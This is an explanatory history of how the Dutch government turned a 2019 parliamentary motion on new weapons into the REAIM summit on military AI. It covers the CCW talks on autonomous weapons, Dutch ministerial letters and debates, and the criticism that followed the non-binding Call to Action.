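# How the Netherlands and South Korea came to start the REAIM summits on military AI

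## What REAIM is, and where talks on autonomous weapons stood before it

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the first one in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. About 80 states joined the closed governmental meeting on the second day. The summit produced a Call to Action, a non-binding statement in which governments asked for more international dialogue on responsible military AI and encouraged one another to share good practice. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month, reports that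 57 states endorsed the Call, including the United States and China. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

For almost a decade before that, governments had discussed AI in war mainly in Geneva, and mainly in talks about autonomous weapons. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Netherlands took an active part in the Geneva talks and was still taking part when it planned the summit.

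### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. There are five so far, including ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A sixth protocol is therefore an obvious form for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2022 eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft of one.

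States took up autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2013, after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the treaty's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which first met in 2017. Every party to the treaty is a member, and other states, international organisations, campaign groups and academics may attend. The group's first mandate was to explore the subject and agree on possible recommendations. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explain that states deliberately left this mandate vague because, after three years of informal talks,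 they still disagreed about what the problem was.

The group usually meets for a week or two a year. States submit papers and debate them, and the group adopts a report, which goes to a meeting of all the treaty's parties. Only that meeting can decide matters such as whether to open negotiations. Both bodies work by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a single state can block a formal decision.

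Much of the group's work is therefore arguing over the wording of its report. In the July 2022 session, the group discussed proposals for the first two days and spent the rest of the week on the draft text. A state that dislikes a passage can withhold its agreement until the passage is removed. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, complained that the first draft that year had contained many elements of a legal response, with majority support, and that the group ended by adopting a "hollowed out report". Acheson writes for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban, but it is not disputed that states can block passages in this way.

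### What states had agreed by 2022

The group's most tangible product is a list of eleven guiding principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the treaty's parties endorsed all eleven that November. According to the principles, international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. When states develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether it would be lawful and should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law, and how much interaction that takes depends on the weapon and the situation. The last principle on the list describes the CCW as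 "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

None of this is legally binding, and much of it restates duties states already had. Still, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw real progress between 2017 and 2019, because states had come to accept that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, though they had not agreed where the limit lies.

The argument over that limit was largely about the phrase "human control". Most states used it. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its own defence directive, and Australia objected that people could read "control" in contradictory ways. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom offered substitutes, including human supervision, involvement and authority. At the American delegation's insistence, the group took "human control" out of its 2019 report as a stand-alone phrase, although earlier reports had contained it. The choice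 of term mattered because a rule based on one could permit what a rule based on the other forbids. For example, a commander who releases a weapon over an area for an hour has exercised judgement, but it is less clear whether that commander has kept control.

This was a defeat for the Netherlands on its main point. Dutch policy rested on "meaningful human control", an idea taken from two official advisory bodies, the AIV on foreign policy and the CAVV on international law. Their report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) called such control essential whenever armed forces deploy an autonomous weapon. Stef Blok, then foreign minister, wrote to parliament about the 2019 talks in his *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), which answered the Koopmans motion, parliament's request that April for work on binding rules for new weapons. Blok was pleased with the principles but disappointed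 that states had reached no consensus on meaningful human control. He had also wanted a more concrete work plan for 2020, with goals for clarifying how existing law applies, but reported that this went too far for some countries.

States also could not agree on how to define an autonomous weapon, and the definition would determine which weapons a ban covered. Russia wanted the group to deal with future systems that have advanced AI and to leave existing automated weapons alone. India proposed the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru thought that was too restrictive. In September 2023, UNODA (2023) reported that there was still no internationally agreed definition.

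### The review conference of December 2021

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners had chosen the December 2021 conference as the time to start treaty negotiations. Preparations went badly. The group published no report in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 it met for twenty days but, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, could not agree on conclusions or even on how to reflect its deliberations.

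The International Committee of the Red Cross and several campaign groups pressed the conference to open negotiations on binding rules. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported on the closing day that it had not done so. The parties gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take the existing protocols as an example, which left a treaty possible, but its mandate did not include negotiating one, and any measure would again need everyone's consent. Amnesty International UK blamed the failure on opposition from Russia and the United States in particular, and noted that campaigners were now considering a separate process outside the UN talks. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had earlier gone outside the CCW and concluded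 treaties without the states that objected.

By the following summer, the options under discussion still ranged from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The two countries that would host the summit seven months later had signed different papers. The Netherlands had signed one with seven other European states, including France and Germany, while South Korea had signed a set of principles and good practices with the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Japan.

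The talks continue without a mandate to negotiate. At the next review conference, which closed on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a report for the advocacy group Lex International, Løvold (2026) attributes the word "elaborate" to Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate".

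### The Dutch change of position

Two weeks before the 2021 conference ended, the AIV and the CAVV gave the Dutch government an update of their 2015 work, which it had requested partly with the conference in view. The AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) distinguishes fully autonomous weapons, which lack meaningful human control, from semi-autonomous ones, which retain some. The committees wanted the government to seek an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and tighter regulation of semi-autonomous ones. They also wanted it to invest in semi-autonomous weapons, because they thought the Dutch armed forces could not do without them.

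The committees based their case for the ban on humanitarian law, which obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and refrain from attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They held that a machine cannot apply these rules independently. In their view, a weapon that picks and attacks its targets with no possibility of human intervention is therefore already unlawful, and a new CCW protocol would only write the prohibition down. For the other weapons, they tried to define control. They said the people who decide to use a weapon need at least a basic understanding of the information it processes and the setting in which it will operate. They wanted states to build that requirement into every stage from design to deployment, and found the eleven guiding principles not concrete enough for this.

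The Dutch government responded on 17 June 2022 with the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), in which the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, sorted the states in the Geneva talks into roughly four groups. The first thought existing law was sufficient. The second wanted it clarified but would not, or not yet, support a ban. The third favoured prohibiting some autonomous weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and regulating the rest. The fourth wanted a new ban covering a large number of systems. The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group. They now accepted in full the recommendation of a ban, which by their own scheme moved the country into the third.

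The acceptance came with conditions. The ministers said that too wide a definition might cover weapons the Netherlands already relied on, naming the Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system, while too narrow a definition would leave the ban with little effect. They also wanted the armed forces to stay free to do research with allies into fully autonomous systems that an adversary might use, even unlawful ones. And they declined to adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control, arguing that stopping a missile over the open sea calls for different limits from chaotic fighting in a crowded city. That is a sensible point, but it meant the Dutch government was asking other states to agree on a concept it would not define itself.

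Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged the growing calls to move the talks out of the CCW, but doubted that a treaty without the main military powers would be effective. Many CCW members, including those powers, had little interest in a separate process. The Netherlands would keep working in the CCW because all the relevant players took part and because, in the ministers' view, the group had shown that it could make progress. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, later chaired the group and spoke in that role to UN delegates in a speech titled *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

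### Why autonomous weapons are only part of military AI

Even complete success in Geneva would have left most military uses of AI untouched. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes the group's subject as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That description excludes a program that searches drone footage and gives an intelligence officer a ranked list of suspected positions. If the officer reads the list and orders a strike, the program may have shaped the decision to kill more than anything else did, but it is not a weapon, and a human selected the target. The description also excludes software that predicts an opponent's movements, compares plans of attack or schedules supplies. The Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023* introduced the summit's subject with data analysis and decision-making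 as its examples of military AI.

The CCW's subject also falls partly outside military AI. As the ministers' worry about the Goalkeeper shows, a definition based on what a weapon does can include older automated systems with no modern AI. Many states in the group wanted this kind of technology-neutral definition so that the discussion could focus on the human role in the use of force.

Some governments had already begun to treat military AI as a whole. The United States adopted ethical principles for all its military uses of AI in February 2020, and NATO agreed on principles of responsible use in 2021. UNODA's list of documents from the December 2021 review conference includes a Chinese position paper on regulating military applications of AI, an unusually broad subject for that setting. But the American and NATO principles covered only those that had adopted them, and the CCW had no mandate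 beyond weapons. In June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would organise an international conference to raise the military use of AI on the world's agenda. They said it would cover more than autonomous weapons, but that they would include the committees' advice and the rise of such weapons where possible.

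## How a motion in the Dutch parliament became a conference plan

When Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament about the conference in July 2022, they presented it as carrying out a motion that the House of Representatives had adopted three years before. But the motion had asked for a treaty or other binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction, and it did not mention artificial intelligence. In between, ministers first declined to seek such rules and then, from early 2021, planned a conference whose subject and purpose kept changing.

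### The Koopmans motion

On 24 April 2019 the House debated the end of the INF treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had announced that it would withdraw because Russia was breaking the treaty, Russia had followed, and the treaty would lapse in a hundred days. Most speakers talked about nuclear weapons, including Sven Koopmans of the VVD, the centre-right liberal party to which Blok also belonged. Koopmans defended NATO's deterrent and called unilateral disarmament naive.

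Koopmans then turned to weapons that he thought would spread more easily than nuclear ones, because they would be cheaper and simpler to build and many more parties could develop them. He named drone swarms and killer robots, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag op te*. He said that Robert Oppenheimer understood what he had made only after the first atomic bomb had gone off, and that with the next generation of weapons this would be too late.

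Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) condensed this in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, the motion Koopmans tabled that day. They argued that technology was producing cheaper, simpler weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale, that these therefore counted as weapons of mass destruction, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They asked the government to work with like-minded countries as a "practical and realistic" driver of a treaty or other binding international rules to control the production, deployment, spread and use of new potential weapons of mass destruction. The rules should be as far-reaching and as widely supported as possible.

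Governments normally reserve the term "weapons of mass destruction" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but in the first premise Koopmans went by how many people a weapon might kill. The demand also involves a trade-off, since the more a treaty forbids, the fewer military powers are likely to join it. The signatories did not say whether strict prohibitions or participation by military powers mattered more, and they asked the government to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Both points later gave ministers considerable freedom.

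Eight members from eight parties signed the motion, including all four parties of the governing coalition. None of the other four motions that day had signatures from both coalition and opposition. Blok said the government would gladly work towards what the motion asked and left the judgement to the House, the phrase Dutch ministers use when they do not object. The House adopted the motion on 14 May. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag* (2019), only Forum for Democracy, a nationalist party on the right, voted against. Such a motion does not legally bind the government, but members can keep asking ministers what they have done about it, as Koopmans did.

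### The first answers

The government's enthusiasm had faded by the time of the vote. On 13 May, the day before the vote, Blok sent the House a letter on whether international norms could control new weapons technologies, as he had promised during the debate. According to his later summary, he wrote that the government did not favour extra rules, such as a treaty, drawn up only with possible future weapons in mind. Three days after the vote, the House's foreign affairs committee asked him how he would carry out the motion.

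In August, shortly before a session of the Geneva expert group, Koopmans (2019) also asked, in *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, how the government was following up on the motion in Geneva and what it had done towards a treaty since the House adopted it. He described the weapons in the motion as ones "such as drones and killer robots".

Blok replied to the committee in the Dutch government's letter of 20 September 2019, giving three reasons against a general treaty. He argued that existing international law, in particular humanitarian law and human rights, applied to new weapons as much as to old ones and was sufficient for now. He also said that extra rules might hamper useful civilian technology, and that new technologies were too diverse for one treaty.

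The last reason is the strongest, because a rule for armed drones would do little about malicious software. The first is weaker than it seems, because humanitarian law mainly governs how armed forces use weapons. It requires states to review new weapons, but does not stop them from building lawful ones in large numbers or selling them. The motion's signatories had asked for control of production and spread as well as use. Blok wrote that existing law covered all three, without explaining how.

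He offered work on separate technologies instead, and reported this as how the government was carrying out the motion. He thought that rivalry between China, the EU and the United States made international norms on AI hard to reach, but he pointed to non-binding principles that the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had each recently drawn up, partly at Dutch initiative. The Netherlands also wanted voluntary norms for cyber operations. It was working on export standards for drones, and planned a conference for the following year where partner countries, companies, experts and campaign groups would discuss standards for the commercial drone industry. So the ministry already saw a conference with a mix of participants as one way of answering the motion, though on a much narrower subject.

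A year later, in the Dutch government's letter of 28 October 2020, Blok repeated almost word for word that existing law was enough for now. But he no longer treated the question as closed. The ministry and the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, would bring legal experts together on 11 November to look for gaps in the law on new weapons technologies and ways to fill them. Blok also planned to speak at a German arms-control conference in Berlin and ask other states to recommit to existing disarmament treaties and export controls.

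### From drone swarms to AI

The conference that became REAIM first appears five months later, in Koopmans and Blok's *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), an exchange of written questions and answers. Koopmans sent his questions on Friday 19 March, two days after a general election, and Blok returned almost four pages of answers the following Monday. Ministers normally have three weeks to answer, so the ministry had probably expected the questions.

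Koopmans asked Blok to confirm that he meant to carry out the motion. He also asked whether Blok agreed that rules should focus less on what the Netherlands may do offensively than on stopping others from using such weapons against it. Blok did not answer that directly, but he mentioned both new forms of arms control and new forms of defence. He thought possible measures ranged from research guidelines, through export controls and agreements on responsible use, to production bans like those on chemical weapons. This went further than his position in 2019, when he had wanted no new treaty, although he still thought each technology needed its own approach.

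His account of the previous months partly explains the shift. The legal experts had concluded that existing law applied in full and was adequate for the time being, which supported his earlier position. But they had added that states might later need to reinterpret it, for example through guiding principles, and should consider a technology's whole life, from development to use. In Berlin, Blok had joined the German, Swedish, Finnish and Czech ministers in calling for an EU process on new technologies and arms control. In February 2021 the Netherlands and Germany had held an EU workshop on military AI and lessons from the civilian debate about "ethical AI". Koopmans had also obtained an amendment to the 2021 budget, after which the government freed capacity for extra work on the subject.

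Asked what he would do that year, Blok wrote that the government intended to hold an international conference in 2021 on the responsible use of new technologies. There it would launch an arms-control initiative on one or a few of these technologies, such as drone swarms or robotics, covering everything from design to export and use. Over the coming months, officials would work out with partners what kind of initiative would help most. One possibility he mentioned was a draft of international rules for consultation.

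The plan therefore existed more than six months before the October 2021 letter made AI its subject, and the first version was much closer to what Koopmans had asked for. It dealt with particular kinds of weapons, aimed at arms control, and might have produced draft rules.

The conference did not take place in 2021. On 11 October, the foreign minister, Ben Knapen, who had been in office for less than three weeks, sent the House a letter that the government had promised in July. He wrote that the government now planned to hold a conference on new technologies and arms control in late 2022, concentrating on one technology, AI. His reasons were that AI was widely regarded as one of the most disruptive technologies and that it had many military uses, which made it a key subject in the debate. He did not mention drone swarms, which the government had dropped from the plan.

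Knapen intended the conference as a starting point, where participants would take a concrete step towards international agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing law. They would discuss the technology's development and production, its spread, and the principles for its use, including use by non-state groups. These topics follow the wording of the motion quite closely, and Knapen called the plan a next step in carrying it out. But he did not mention a treaty or binding rules, and he wanted to reach beyond the like-minded countries the motion had named, because he thought agreements would be more effective if more states supported them.

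A caretaker government was in office while coalition talks continued, and Knapen left the final decision on the conference's aims and intended results to the next cabinet. The plan itself was hardly in doubt, since he also announced expert meetings and consultations for the following months.

### The new cabinet's version

Hoekstra and Ollongren took office in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In their letter of 8 July, which begins with the war, they wrote that peace and security could not be taken for granted and that the country had to keep investing in armed forces able to defend it. AI was developing fast, and other countries worried about unpredictable systems, a lack of human control and the escalation of violence. This made it urgent to work out how to deal with military AI responsibly.

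The ministers wanted as many countries as possible to agree on a joint international agenda for the responsible development and use of military AI, which states could then develop further in the UN and regional organisations. This goal was more modest than Knapen's concrete step towards agreements, but the work was further along. The two ministries had by then consulted governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and had begun closer talks with 17 countries about the conference's possible political outcome.

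The ministries moved the event to early 2023 to make it more effective and to fit it in with existing forums and meetings. On 5 October, Hoekstra told a parliamentary committee that it would fall just before the Munich Security Conference, the yearly gathering of ministers and defence officials. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records that meeting, though its closing list of promises wrongly puts the summit in January. The conference opened on 17 February, the day after the summit ended. Hoekstra did not say the ministries had chosen the date for this reason, but it would make sense, because a minister on the way to Munich could stop in The Hague.

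By then Hoekstra had announced the plan at the UN General Assembly in New York. *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, the Dutch government's September announcement, gives the aim as an agenda that will "ultimately lead to international agreements". Hoekstra sounded more urgent, saying that if states did not make agreements on military AI now, "we will regret it later". Two weeks later he played down expectations in committee, telling members that the Netherlands would not come anywhere near solving the problem in February and that he hoped for a few follow-up steps.

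Hoekstra also told the committee that, as far as he could tell, the ministry had been considering a conference on military AI before he arrived, and the earlier papers support his account. Four foreign ministers served between the March 2021 plan and the announcement in New York, so the continuity must have come largely from officials. Hoekstra's own contribution was to keep the conference after Russia invaded Ukraine. He said that he and his colleagues had discussed whether anyone would still be interested during the war, and had decided that its horrors made the subject more urgent.

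### What the Netherlands hoped to gain

Ministers gave several reasons for the initiative over time. The earliest was the wish to lead in arms control. In March 2021 Blok wrote that the Netherlands wanted to play a leading role in international discussions of new technologies, and linked this to a Dutch tradition of opposing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Knapen wrote much the same. Hoekstra told the committee that the country organises about one international conference a year, and that it would not have chosen military AI for this one if it did not want a leading role in that field.

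Support for the international legal order comes up just as early. Blok wanted agreements that would limit the risks of new technologies and strengthen that order, and he wanted states to recommit to existing disarmament treaties. Knapen hoped the conference would renew states' engagement with those treaties, and believed that Dutch expertise in AI would help. This aim is plausible for a country that cannot protect itself through its own military strength and whose seat of government hosts several international courts.

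The Netherlands also had economic and military aims. Blok had written in March 2021 that the country wanted to keep its technological edge. Knapen repeated this in his letter and added the aim of a level playing field for the country and its companies, which he considered essential because civilian firms develop most new technology. The argument seems to be that if only some countries restrain their companies, the others gain an advantage, so a country that expects to accept limits would want its competitors to accept them too. If so, the commercial aim supports international agreements, but it can also work against them, since a government that wants to stay ahead has reason to prefer loose rules. Knapen did not discuss what would happen if the two aims conflicted.

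The needs of the armed forces became prominent only in the third plan. Knapen had signed his letter alone and mentioned using AI to protect national security. In the Dutch government's letter of July 2022, Ollongren, the defence minister, and Hoekstra wrote that cooperation between their ministries would keep the conference balanced between the risks of AI and the need for it in defence. They expected the conference to help with the defence white paper published that June, especially its plans to react faster to threats and to work more closely with companies and research institutes. In the September announcement, AI was described as "essential for high-tech, future-proof armed forces".

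The war cannot explain why the Netherlands wanted a conference, because it began four months after Knapen's letter and almost a year after Blok's answers. It does help to explain why ministers later defended the conference partly as useful to the armed forces. Ministers gave all of these reasons to parliament or the public, and they had an interest in presenting a plan they had inherited as a response to current events.

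### Whether the summit carried out the motion

The change is easiest to see with the successive aims side by side.

| Date | Subject | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | New potential weapons of mass destruction | A treaty or other binding rules |
| March 2021 | New technologies, for example drone swarms and robotics | An arms-control initiative, possibly with draft rules |
| October 2021 | Military uses of AI | A concrete step towards agreements on norms, based on existing law |
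| July 2022 | Development and use of AI for military operations | A joint international agenda |
| September 2022 | Responsible use of AI in the military domain | An agenda leading in the end to international agreements |

The ministers' claim that the conference carried out the motion has some merit. Koopmans and his co-signatories had asked for a practical and realistic effort with the widest possible support. In 2022, with Russia at war and the talks in Geneva stalled, a government could reasonably conclude that a binding treaty was out of reach and that agreement on an agenda was the most it could get. The motion also led ministers to report on the subject. Blok wrote that the Netherlands had taken the subject up partly because of the motion, and the first known plan for the conference is in an answer to the motion's author. Without the motion, the Netherlands might still have held a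 conference on military AI, since Germany was already holding similar ones, but there is no sign in the papers that the plan had a separate origin.

The military side of the 2022 plan is also somewhat in line with Koopmans's views. He supported nuclear deterrence and was most concerned about what others might do to the Netherlands.

Still, the later claim that the conference carried out the motion goes too far. The motion's one firm requirement was binding rules, and the ministers had given that up before they invited anyone. The Call to Action that states endorsed in The Hague was voluntary, as the ministers' plan for an agenda had made likely. The subject had also changed. It now included AI that plans supplies or sorts intelligence, which is not a weapon of mass destruction by anyone's definition, and excluded cheap engineered viruses, which Blok had discussed under the same motion in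 2021. Knapen's description of the conference as a next step is easier to defend, provided that binding rules remained the goal. The September announcement kept "international agreements" as the eventual goal, without saying whether they would be binding.

Koopmans had mentioned killer robots in his speech and again in his questions that August, and a treaty on such autonomous weapons was under discussion in Geneva. But in July 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren assured parliament that they did not intend the conference to take any decisions on these weapons outside the CCW.

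## Why the summit was about military AI and not a ban on autonomous weapons

Three weeks before their July 2022 letter, Hoekstra and Ollongren had accepted the advice to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They could have used the conference to pursue that ban, but they chose the much wider subject of military AI, which included such weapons as only one topic.

In their July letter, the Dutch ministers defined the subject as AI for military operations, meaning the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead to it. This includes AI in weapons as well as software that analyses data or helps a commander choose between options. The ministers wanted participants to consider the whole life of the technology, from research and education to its introduction in the armed forces. Their questions included what extensive use of AI would mean for accountability and the protection of civilians,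 and how AI could remain an aid to people during a conflict.

Beginning with research makes sense because some problems arise long before a system reaches the battlefield. Software trained to recognise vehicles using pictures from one country may make mistakes in another, and an officer who sees only the output may not notice. The ministers put data bias, reliability, predictability and explainability on the programme. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not address such faults in software that only gives advice.

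### The debate of 5 October 2022

That October, two House committees discussed autonomous weapons with the ministers at the request of D66, a progressive liberal party. Only four members attended, and they split evenly on whether the Netherlands should press ahead with a treaty.

According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party (SP), who also spoke for Labour, wanted a treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partly autonomous ones. He said Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico agreed. He would have welcomed a treaty through the CCW, but he thought the Netherlands should take an initiative elsewhere if a country such as Russia refused, as it could. He asked whether the ministers could put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the February conference and start work on a treaty there.

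Salima Belhaj of D66 said countries had been waiting on the CCW for years and that nothing was happening or would happen soon. She wanted a parallel process with willing states, and considered the conference the ideal moment to take large steps towards a treaty. She answered the objection that adversaries would ignore a treaty by saying that governments can pressure them through sanctions and trade agreements.

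Both members mentioned the treaty on cluster munitions as a precedent. A month later Human Rights Watch (2022) argued much the same, urging governments to take the stalled talks out of the CCW. They could negotiate independently, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions, or in the UN General Assembly, as they had on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Neither route gives a single government a veto, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote.

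Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats (CDA) asked how ethical it was to renounce autonomous weapons if that left the country vulnerable to states that kept them. He said people could not shoot down a large swarm of drones unaided because there would be too many, moving too fast. He also recalled that the INF treaty had collapsed because one party did not keep to it, and thought a similar surprise with autonomous weapons could be disastrous. He wanted the Netherlands to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons only together with its NATO allies.

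Peter Valstar of the VVD shared that condition. He also saw little use in accepting limits without knowing whether others kept to them, so he wanted any agreement to include inspections or other checks that possible adversaries also accepted. He thought it wrong to ban weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to defend the Netherlands with them. He remarked in passing that the CCW dealt with limited categories of identifiable weapons, while AI had much broader uses, many of them both civilian and military. The ministers made a similar argument for a broad conference, but Valstar used it to argue for caution in Geneva.

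Hoekstra tried to satisfy both sides. He agreed with Belhaj that difficulty was no excuse for doing nothing, but he said a ban made sense only if nearly every country accepted it and states could verify and enforce it in practice. He so considered work with like-minded countries inside the UN and the CCW by far the most effective route, since states would eventually have to agree there. He also played down members' hopes for the February conference.

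Hoekstra's argument is stronger against a small treaty than for the CCW. The CCW talks were far from meeting his conditions, and the consensus rule let the states least interested in a ban block it. Belhaj told him she would have agreed if nobody had tried the CCW yet, but years of talks had shown that it did not work. Hoekstra replied that the matter was serious enough to keep trying, which is true but does not explain why the next attempt should go better.

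The disagreement was largely about what a treaty without the main military powers could achieve. Belhaj and Van Dijk expected it to set a standard that would also put pressure on countries that did not join, while Boswijk and Valstar expected it to weaken those that did. This second concern is more serious for autonomous weapons than for landmines, because an army without fast automated defences may be unable to stop a drone swarm. But Belhaj pointed out that she wanted to ban only fully autonomous weapons, and that the Netherlands was proud of its semi-autonomous ones, such as the Goalkeeper. Much of what Boswijk wanted to protect would therefore have remained legal, as long as states could agree on where full autonomy begins.

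Hoekstra was more accommodating about the agenda. He said that military AI and autonomous weapons overlapped and that he was open to linking them. But he added that the political part of such a conference usually lasts only a day and that other meetings already dealt with autonomous weapons. He promised to write to the House before the summit. Van Dijk said he had heard no new positions and asked for a further debate.

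D66, the CDA and the VVD all belonged to the governing coalition, so the dispute divided the government's own supporters. All three could accept a conference on military AI that did not decide on a ban, and Boswijk explicitly welcomed it. The broad subject may therefore have been convenient for the government, but ministers had chosen it a year before the debate and never gave coalition politics as a reason.

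### Autonomous weapons in the programme

The promised letter came on 26 January 2023. An internal foreign ministry note, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Toezegging M om de Kamer uiterlijk 15 januari 2023 te zullen informeren* (2023), confirms that Hoekstra made the promise in response to Van Dijk's questions. In the letter, the Dutch ministers called meaningful human control essential in the discussion of autonomous weapons. They added that AI mattered for more than weapons and would be largely decisive for data analysis, decision support and intelligence gathering. They listed drone swarms and nuclear command among the summit's subsidiary themes, but not autonomous weapons as such.

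Participants still discussed autonomous weapons at the summit. The peace research institute SIPRI (2023) held a session on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, where experts considered how far, if at all, armed forces may let a machine make the assessments that the law requires before an attack. IRW, a Utrecht University group that studies remote warfare, helped run another session on the use, impact and regulation of algorithms in war. More than 300 people attended, and one speaker complained that states had made little legal progress. According to Just Security, human control and human-machine cooperation were the most discussed topics in the open sessions, where the Red Cross and Amnesty International also presented their positions on autonomous weapons.

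So Van Dijk got part of what he had asked for. But outside organisations ran most of these sessions, apart from the closed governmental meeting, and they had no power to start negotiations.

### The criticism and the ministers' reply

The CCW's 2022 meetings ended without a move towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for such a treaty, then said it looked forward to the upcoming conferences in the Netherlands and Costa Rica.

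The outcome disappointed the Stop Killer Robots coalition. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), it criticised the Dutch Call to Action and a set of voluntary guidelines that the United States had announced the same day. It called both texts vague about what states should and should not do, and complained that their release at the closing ceremony had left participants no chance to discuss them properly. It argued that support for a treaty was growing outside the deadlocked CCW, and that both texts worked against that momentum.

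Human Rights Watch raised a similar objection, saying that the Dutch and American initiatives failed to address the need for new international law on autonomy in weapons. It contrasted them with the communiqué that Latin American and Caribbean states issued in Costa Rica a week later, which called for urgent negotiations on binding rules. The passage appears in Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, and Just Security attributes it to Human Rights Watch. The organisation's widely reported warning against tinkering with political declarations, however, was about the American text. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, presents the warning as a challenge to the United States. In the same report, Jessica Dorsey, who led the Utrecht project,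 called the summit's own statement too weak and asked about enforcement.

Four days after the summit, Alexander Hammelburg of D66 asked the ministers why they had not sought a commitment from states to ban fully autonomous weapons and strictly regulate AI in the defence industry. The ministers replied on 11 April, in an exchange published as Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023). They wrote that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject on the international agenda and improve understanding of it, which should eventually contribute to stronger regulation. They also repeated their June 2022 objections to negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

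They also considered the Call to Action compatible with their efforts toward a ban, and there is some evidence that the Netherlands kept up those efforts. It had joined 70 states in a UN statement on autonomous weapons the previous autumn, and it took part in the Costa Rica conference. But compatibility is a low standard, since the United States, which had long opposed binding rules on such weapons, could endorse the same text.

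The ministers were also careful about which ban they supported. When Hammelburg asked about fully autonomous weapons, they answered that states should prohibit those that cannot be used in accordance with international law. The AIV and the CAVV already considered fully autonomous weapons unlawful, so for them this meant a ban on all such weapons. But a government that believed a fully autonomous weapon could comply with the law could accept the ministers' ban and keep the weapon.

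In June 2023, partly at the request of the House's defence committee, the ministers explained again how the summit related to the CCW. They wrote in the Dutch government's letter that REAIM was broader than the mandate of the expert group in Geneva and was not an alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's internal note *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), drafted that April, contains the same line and adds that binding agreements, on autonomous weapons or on other military AI, are useful only if enough countries support them. The ministers left that addition out of the letter, but it matches what Hoekstra had told the committee in October.

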